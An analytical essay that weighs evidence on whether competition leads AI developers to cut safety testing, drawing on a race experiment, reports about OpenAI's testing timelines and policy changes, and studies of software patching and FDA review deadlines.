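Nobody can compare the same AI developer with and without competition, so we can't directly measure whether rivals push developers to cut safety work. The developers' history is hard to interpret because other things changed while competition grew. Models became more capable, which gave testers more to look for. Automated tests made some of the work cheaper, and new laws in California and the EU required more safety documents. Experiments can hold such things constant, and researchers have measured the effects of rivals and deadlines in older industries.

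### An AI race between paired players

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, recruited volunteers online and paired them as rival companies developing a technology. In each round, both players simultaneously chose safe or unsafe development. A safe move advanced a company one step and an unsafe move one and a half. An unsafe move also earned more immediately, with 2.4 points against a safe rival and 2 against an unsafe one, compared with 1 and 0.6 for a safe move. Players could see each other's last move, earnings, risk and position. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20% chance of being the last, so races lasted nine rounds on average and players didn't know in advance when theirs would end.

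The player ahead at the end won 100 points, and tied players shared them. But a winner or a tied player could then suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of the player's moves that were unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. In the 60% group, a winner who had made unsafe moves a third of the time had a 20% chance of a setback.

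These rules imply the following expected earnings for a player in a race of nine rounds:

| How the two play | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both always safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Both always unsafe | 61 | 27 | 7 |
| One unsafe move against a rival who is always safe | 109 | 103 | 99 |

Two players who always make the unsafe move lose almost everything when the maximum risk is 90%. But a single unsafe move is tempting in all three groups, because a lead of half a step wins the whole prize and one move adds little risk.

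Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that people would play more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%. They also expected people's general attitude to risk, measured by a choice between gambles, to help predict their moves. But unsafe moves were almost equally common at both risk levels, and people's choices between gambles didn't significantly predict how they played.

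The researchers added the 10% group after seeing the first results. A simple comparison showed a difference between this group and the other two, but the paper is inconsistent about the direction. One graph's caption reports fewer unsafe moves at 10%, while the regression estimates suggest more.

Fernández Domingos and Han then looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions that 338 players made from the second round onward. The clearest was that players were more likely to choose unsafe if their rival had just done so. For players whose own last move was safe, the coefficient was 0.64, so the odds of choosing unsafe were about 1.9 times as high (e^0.64) after an unsafe move by the rival as after a safe one. If such a player would choose unsafe 50% of the time after a safe move by the rival, they would do so about 65% of the time after an unsafe move.

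People may react to each other's unsafe moves less strongly than that. If two people who both like unsafe moves are paired, each will often play unsafe after the other, even if neither is reacting. The researchers' preplanned analysis, which allows for some pairs being riskier than others throughout, gives a coefficient of only 0.28, or about 1.3 times the odds. This estimate narrowly misses the usual standard of statistical significance (p = 0.057).

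The evidence that falling behind makes people less safe is weaker still, although the paper's title makes that claim. When both players had just played safe, each step a player was ahead reduced their odds of choosing unsafe by about a quarter. This result is barely significant if the analysis accounts for the player's first move in the race (p = 0.048), and not significant otherwise (p = 0.11). When the player's own last move was unsafe, the estimate reverses, and leaders are slightly more likely to play unsafe again.

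The rules may also explain why players who were behind took risks. Unlike real developers, who can cause an accident even when they are behind, players could suffer a setback only if they won or tied. An unsafe move therefore carried no risk for a trailing player unless it helped the player catch up.

To explain the pattern, Fernández Domingos and Han built a model with four kinds of player. One is always safe and one is always unsafe. The other two copy their rival's last move, one after starting safe and the other after starting unsafe. The kinds that earn more spread through the population. When competition between the kinds is strong enough to leave little to chance, players who are always unsafe dominate at a maximum risk of 10%, copiers who start unsafe dominate at 60%, and copiers who start safe dominate at 90%. The researchers chose these four kinds after seeing the data, and the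 model fits best when much of the behavior is random, so the explanation still needs to be tested in later experiments.

Copying can also keep a race safe. Two players who copy each other and both start safe will stay safe. Similarly, firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model keep to a slow pace because each would speed up if the other did. If developers behave like these players, letting them see that their rivals are being careful helps a great deal.

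### What the players could not harm

The rules were fixed, so better technology, cheaper tests or new laws can't explain the players' choices. But the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of competition, since every player had exactly one rival. Measuring that effect would also require a group of players who raced alone, for a prize that didn't depend on anyone else's position. Their unsafe moves would show how much risk people take just because speed is rewarded.

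The players risked only their own earnings, so the experiment can't show whether competition makes people more willing to endanger others. The worry about AI is largely about harm to outsiders, like the damage to Hugging Face, and about disasters that would hurt every developer at once. If setbacks in the game also hurt other people, players might be more careful, because many don't want to hurt strangers, or they might play the same way, because they would lose no money by it.

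It is also weak evidence of how a company decides. A volunteer playing for a small sum has no lawyers or safety staff, no reputation to protect, and no investors asking about next quarter's results.

### Time for testing before release

The best-known evidence from a real developer is about how long OpenAI tests its models. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* summarizes a Financial Times report from April 2025. Testers had six months for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, but only days for the reasoning model o3. People involved said that tests had become less thorough and lacked resources, and that OpenAI wanted to keep pace with Meta, Google and xAI. Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025) repeats the main claim but relies on the same report, so it isn't independent confirmation.

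According to one person quoted by Windows Central, testers discovered dangerous capabilities in GPT-4 only after two months of work, and would have missed them if they had stopped after a week. Windows Central also cites a 2024 report that OpenAI sent invitations to the GPT-4o launch party before the safety team had run its tests. A source said, "We basically failed at the process."

OpenAI responded that automation had made testing more efficient. Johannes Heidecke, who led its safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. Greater efficiency could explain part of the change. A program can put thousands of questions to a model overnight, and testers who have already studied one model know where to look in the next.

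The comparison between six months and a few days also exaggerates the change. Six months was the most time any of GPT-4's testers had, and some of o3's testers may have had more than a few days. A developer that releases models more often changes less each time. Suppose it used to release one model a year, tested for 24 weeks, and now releases six a year, each tested for four weeks. It still does 24 weeks of testing a year, although each model gets five sixths less.

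Automation is a poorer explanation for tests that OpenAI didn't run, since a more efficient company could have run them too. OpenAI had committed to testing versions of its models specially trained for a dangerous task, such as helping with biological weapons. These tests show what a determined criminal might get out of a model, and they require custom data and outside experts. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had run them only on older, less capable models. The Decoder adds that the safety report on o3-mini, a smaller reasoning model, gives such a result for GPT-4o but none for newer models.

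OpenAI also let the testers examine checkpoints, or intermediate versions of a model, while it continued to train the model. Overlapping testing with training saves time, but nobody outside the company then tests the changes made at the end. A former technical employee called this bad practice. OpenAI replied that the checkpoints were almost identical to the final models.

Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (July 2026) reported that some testers were getting far less time before a release than they used to, in some cases days instead of weeks. Testers often had to share one connection to the model, which limited how many requests they could send, and tests of security skills were becoming too expensive because they needed more and more computing power.

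If a developer limits how many requests a tester can send each day, a short test is much more likely than a long one to miss a rare failure, even if the testing is automated. Suppose a tester can send 10,000 requests a day, and a model fails dangerously in one of every 100,000. The tester has about a 39% chance of seeing the failure at least once in five days, but 88% in three weeks.

Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, calculate how weak testing delays the discovery of danger. They rank capabilities on a single scale of danger. If tests have the same sensitivity *r* everywhere on the scale, the chance of noticing that a model has passed a threshold is

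1 − e^(−*r* × *d*),

where *d* is how far past the threshold the model is. With a sensitivity of 1, testers have a 63% chance of noticing when the model is one unit past the threshold. If the sensitivity is only 0.5, the chance is 39%. For a 90% chance of detection, the model would have to be 2.3 units past the threshold in the first case and 4.6 in the second. A developer that raises capability quickly without improving its tests may therefore go a long way past a danger level before finding out.

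Bova and colleagues name competition between laboratories as one possible cause of late detection, because it can keep testers from building up the resources they need or stop anyone from acting on what the testers find. They have no data on how often this happens. Their model helps to show what could be lost by shortening tests, but not who or what shortened them.

The record of testing time therefore doesn't separate the effect of competition from other causes. The strongest sign that competition played a part is that people involved in the testing gave it as the reason. They could be mistaken about management's motives, and testers nearly always want more time. But rising capability should have led to longer tests rather than shorter ones, and more efficient testing can't explain missing tests or limits on access, while pressure to release soon explains both.

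### Promises that depend on rivals

On 15 April 2025, a few days after the report about o3, OpenAI updated its Preparedness Framework. In a new clause, OpenAI wrote that if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements."

To use the clause, OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed and publicly admit that it was making an adjustment. It would also have to judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably than the other developer's.

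There is a reasonable argument for such a clause. If criminals can already get help with a virus from a rival's model, OpenAI's filters will stop few of them while still wrongly blocking some biologists from getting help.

But the clause also lets the least careful developer influence everyone else's standards. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards stop 95% of dangerous requests and a rival's stop 40%. If OpenAI weakened its safeguards until they stopped only 41%, they would still be more protective than the rival's. Only the condition about overall risk would prevent this, and OpenAI itself decides whether it has met that condition. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism, as did another change in the same update, which made it voluntary to consider whether a model could spread disinformation and undermine democracy.

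This clause is tied more directly to competition than the record of testing time, because a rival's release would trigger it and cheaper tests or a new law would not. However, it describes what OpenAI might do and doesn't show that the company has lowered a safeguard.

Anthropic went further in February 2026, when it revised its Responsible Scaling Policy, which plays a similar role to OpenAI's framework. The new version dropped a pledge to pause development if the company didn't have adequate safeguards. According to Semafor's report at the time, *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

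In Fudenberg and Koh's model, only a firm with a lead can remove the danger by slowing down alone, which is one reason to make a pledge conditional on having a lead. But a pledge to pause is most useful when the race is close, because that is when a company is most tempted to continue. Anthropic's new policy keeps the pledge only for when the company would lose least by pausing.

The condition refers to competitors, so competition must have been at least part of Anthropic's reasoning. Dario Amodei's request for coordinated pacing seven months later is consistent with this. However, a company that weakens its promises does not necessarily act less safely. Both companies stopped some of their training in 2026 after loosening their rules.

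### Published tests and outside testers

Developers also do some safety work that they didn't do a few years ago. OpenAI says it has supported independent evaluations of early versions of its models since GPT-4, and that it now works with various outside organizations, which can use their own methods to investigate a capability or risk. With the 2025 framework, it planned to publish more about how it designs safeguards and checks that they work, in addition to its reports on what a model can do.

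This growth suggests that competition hasn't simply destroyed safety work. But more testers with less time each can miss problems that a few testers with plenty of time would find. Twelve teams with two weeks each have the same total working time as one team with 24 weeks, but if a problem takes two months of work to uncover, as the dangerous capabilities of GPT-4 reportedly did, all twelve could miss it.

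The growth is also hard to attribute to the market. More capable models need more tests regardless of competition, and the law now requires some of the documents. OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices fit California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the code of practice under the EU's AI Act. OpenAI says its Preparedness Framework includes internal practices that go beyond current legal requirements. Those extra practices are better evidence for Jensen Huang's view than the documents are, because no law forced OpenAI to adopt them.

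Independent grades, such as those in the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, can show which developers do more safety work than others, but not how competition affected that work, because all the companies compete with one another. A company may get a better grade than its rival because of its managers' beliefs, its customers or the country it works in. A grade based on published documents can also rise when a company writes more about the same work. A more informative comparison would follow one company's grade, under unchanged criteria, before and after a close competitor appeared.

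If some developers do much more safety work than others and still keep up with the leading developers, competition can't be forcing everyone down to the same minimum. It may still lead all of them to do less than they would without rivals.

### Competition and software patches

Competition seems to speed up one kind of safety work, the patching of security flaws in software. Once somebody discovers a flaw, attackers can use it until the vendor writes a patch and customers install it. Several vendors often have the same flaw in their products. *Competition and patching of security vulnerabilities* (Arora, Forman and colleagues, 2010) compared flaws shared by different numbers of vendors and measured how long each vendor took to release a patch.

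They found that vendors patched faster when more of their direct competitors had the same flaw. Vendors in other markets had an effect too, even though they weren't competing for the same customers. An earlier version of the research, Arora, Forman and colleagues (2005), in *Competitive and Strategic Effects in the Timing of Patch Release*, gives estimates for two separate causes:

- Customers can compare vendors and punish the slow ones. This competition brought patches forward by 52 days on average.
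- When one vendor releases a patch, it implicitly reveals the flaw, and attackers can then use it against everyone who hasn't patched. This threat brought patches forward by about 24 days.

Larger vendors were also faster. A vendor with 10% higher sales of the product released its patch about 2.5 days sooner.

This research isolates the effect of competition much better than the history of AI testing does. It covers many flaws and vendors, and a general improvement in technology or a new law would affect vendors whether they had many rivals or few. The comparison is imperfect because a flaw that many vendors share may also get more publicity or be easier to fix. Patch speed is also only one part of security, and the result may not hold for free software, whose makers lose no sales when a patch is late.

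Conditions favored the market because customers bore much of the harm themselves and could see when one vendor had fixed a known flaw and another hadn't. Some AI faults are similar. If a jailbreak works on several companies' models and a journalist publishes it, business customers will notice who blocks it first. A developer can fix a model on its own servers without waiting for customers to install anything, so it can respond faster than a traditional software vendor.

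Patching also happens after release, when speed and safety mostly require the same thing. Before release, a vendor must choose between finding more bugs and selling sooner. Arora, Caulkins and Telang modeled this choice in *Sell First, Fix Later* (2003). Writing a patch costs about the same whether 1,000 or a million customers use it, so a vendor with a large market has a reason to release a product early with more bugs and fix it later. In their model, a monopolist releases later, and with fewer bugs, than is best for society. When two firms compete, the one whose product customers value more always releases earlier than a monopolist would, with more bugs at first, but it invests more in patches.

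Together, the model and the data suggest that competition may make AI developers faster at fixing known faults but less patient about looking for unknown ones. This trade-off may well benefit customers of an office program that occasionally crashes, but it is a bad one if the first failure does most of the damage, for example by helping someone release a virus.

### Drug reviews close to a deadline

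Drug regulation offers evidence on how deadlines affect safety reviews. Until 1992 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had no binding time limit for reviewing new drugs, and critics complained that it was too slow. Congress then let it collect fees from drug companies in return for faster decisions. By 2008 the FDA was promising to decide 90% of applications within ten months, and the fees paid for about half of the $680 million it spent on reviews.

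Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008), in *Drug Review Deadlines and Subsequent Safety Problems*, compared drugs that the FDA approved shortly before a deadline with those it approved at other times. Among the first group, 14% later had a serious safety problem, compared with 3% of the others. The FDA pointed out mistakes in the data, and Carpenter published corrected figures. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* reports them for drugs approved between 1993 and 2005:

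| Time of approval | Drugs | Later withdrawn or given the most severe warning |
|---|---|---|
| Close to a deadline | 88 | 15% |
| Any other time | 226 | 5% |

The difference is large, but it depends on few drugs. The percentages correspond to about 13 drugs with problems in the first group and 11 in the second. At the lower rate, we would expect four in the first group. Carpenter admitted that his team had missed four or five severe warnings, and said the FDA had missed many as well. With such small numbers, errors of that size can change the result considerably.

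The bigger difficulty is that the FDA didn't choose at random which drugs to approve near a deadline. A drug with puzzling side effects is more likely to cause safety problems later, and it also takes longer to review, so it is more likely to reach the deadline. *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) compares similar drugs over a longer period to reduce this problem. It again finds that approvals piled up just before deadlines and that these drugs had more safety problems.

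Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli, in *Time Enough for Safety*, said the 2012 study contained clear errors and left out obvious differences between the drugs. After they corrected for both, the link was neither robust nor statistically significant. Nardinelli was an FDA economist who had already defended the agency's figures in 2008, so he wasn't neutral, but that doesn't refute his statistics. A non-significant result also doesn't prove that deadlines are harmless, especially when serious problems are rare. The most we can say is that deadlines may have made reviews worse.

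Even if Carpenter is right, his studies concern deadlines, not competition. The FDA has no rival that will approve the same drug first. The deadline came from regulation, which shows that government rules can create time pressure as well as relieve it. In AI, rivals may cause a developer to set an early launch date, and that date may then cause testers to do worse work. Carpenter's studies are relevant only to the second step.

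The 2012 study suggests how that could happen. Evidence from the FDA's advisory committees indicated that reviewers may have cut short the last stages of their work, when they discuss remaining doubts and decide how to warn doctors about risks. An AI developer in a hurry might likewise complete its main tests but not repeat them on the final version, or leave too little time to build safeguards against the problems it found. Outsiders who saw only a list of completed tests wouldn't notice.

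A deadline doesn't always have this effect. Carpenter and colleagues imagine a dean who forbids professors to spend more than 30 minutes grading a paper. Professors who already took 15 minutes will carry on as usual, but those who took an hour will have to leave something out. Similarly, a launch date affects safety work only if the tests and any repairs would otherwise have taken longer.

The FDA can miss a deadline or refuse a drug, although it may lose money and reputation by being late. An AI developer can postpone a launch too, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra, but the people who make that decision are also responsible for the lost sales. The developer may therefore find it harder than the FDA to delay.

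The benefits of faster decisions may outweigh the harm from mistakes made under deadlines, as Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge. A patient may benefit greatly from getting an effective drug a year sooner, for example. The same could be true of an AI model that helps doctors or programmers. If so, there would still be a trade-off between speed and safety, but society would have good reason to accept it.
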